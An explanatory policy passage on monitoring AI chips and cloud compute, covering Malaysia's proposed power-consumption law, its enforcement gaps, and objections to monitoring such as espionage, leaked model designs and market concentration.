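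Comparing imports with electricity use could expose such a scheme, but only if many chips are missing. According to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*, an H200 is rated at 700 watts and a B200 at 1,000, but neither necessarily draws its full rating, and cooling and other equipment also use power. If a site draws 50 megawatts and its GPUs use between 50% and 70% of that, it could contain 25,000 B200s or 50,000 H200s, so the comparison would not reveal a few thousand missing chips. A site that had imported 50,000 H200s but drew only 5 megawatts would warrant an inspection.

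The same law would charge operators for electricity they reserve but don't use, which would make it more expensive to keep an empty building as a cover. But inspectors would need serial numbers and site access to count chips reliably, and the minister has not said whether the law will provide either.

The plan has other gaps. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports that the plan covers only GPUs under US export controls and that the government does not expect to present the bill to parliament until 2027. Operators therefore face the US deadline of 17 February first. The ministry also had no details of the operators' Chinese customers. An analyst quoted in The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026) explains that most operators have signed confidentiality agreements and that landlords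 may not know who uses the chips.

Malaysia has controlled exports of American AI chips since July 2025, but Johari told parliament on 1 December that "we do not even know who is importing these chips," according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. He has asked Washington for a list of the buyers. The government would also need data centres' records of their tenants to trace a chip from the factory to its user.

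### Objections to monitoring

Customers worry that monitoring will expose their secrets. Billing records contain no code or data, but Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies in which researchers recovered the design and weights of models from physical measurements, so a regulator's probe could be used for spying. One remedy is to take fewer measurements. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier did almost as well with one reading in 256, and a slower meter should also leak less, though that would need testing. The device could also report only the classifier's result and delete the measurements.

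Providers have little reason to monitor customers closely, because they would lose the ones they report. A rule can discourage ignorance, as BIS does by treating missing answers as a red flag. Inspectors can also compare a provider's reports with readings from their own meters, but only where they can enter the building.

Customers who dislike monitoring can also move. *Governing Through the Cloud* warns that one country acting alone may drive the riskiest projects to places with less supervision. It suggests selling advanced chips only to countries that join the scheme. The November 2026 rule applies similar pressure by threatening countries that tolerate evasion. This pressure lasts only while American chips lead, and it does not stop someone from switching from a monitored model to an open one on a private server.

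A system for detecting illegal training could also be used for espionage. In 2022, the US government used a surveillance law to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts, and a 2017 Chinese law requires companies to assist the country's intelligence services. Foreign customers may reasonably doubt that either state would use cloud records only for AI safety. The paper proposes letting providers report to the government of the customer's own country, which would pass on only what an agreement allows. Allies might accept this, but the US would be unlikely to rely on China to report on Alibaba.

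Monitoring may strengthen the largest companies, which can most easily afford lawyers and compliance staff. Analysts quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia's data centres towards American giants* (2026) expect Malaysia's market to shift towards American cloud companies and operators without Chinese customers. Part of that shift is due to the licence exemption for American companies rather than to monitoring. High thresholds for monitoring would spare small providers the compliance expense but leave them unmonitored.

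The large cloud companies also compete with some of the tenants they would monitor. Google, for example, could use detailed records of Anthropic's training runs on Google's chips to predict when the next Claude will be released. A law could bar a provider's own AI developers from seeing such records, or require an independent auditor to keep them.
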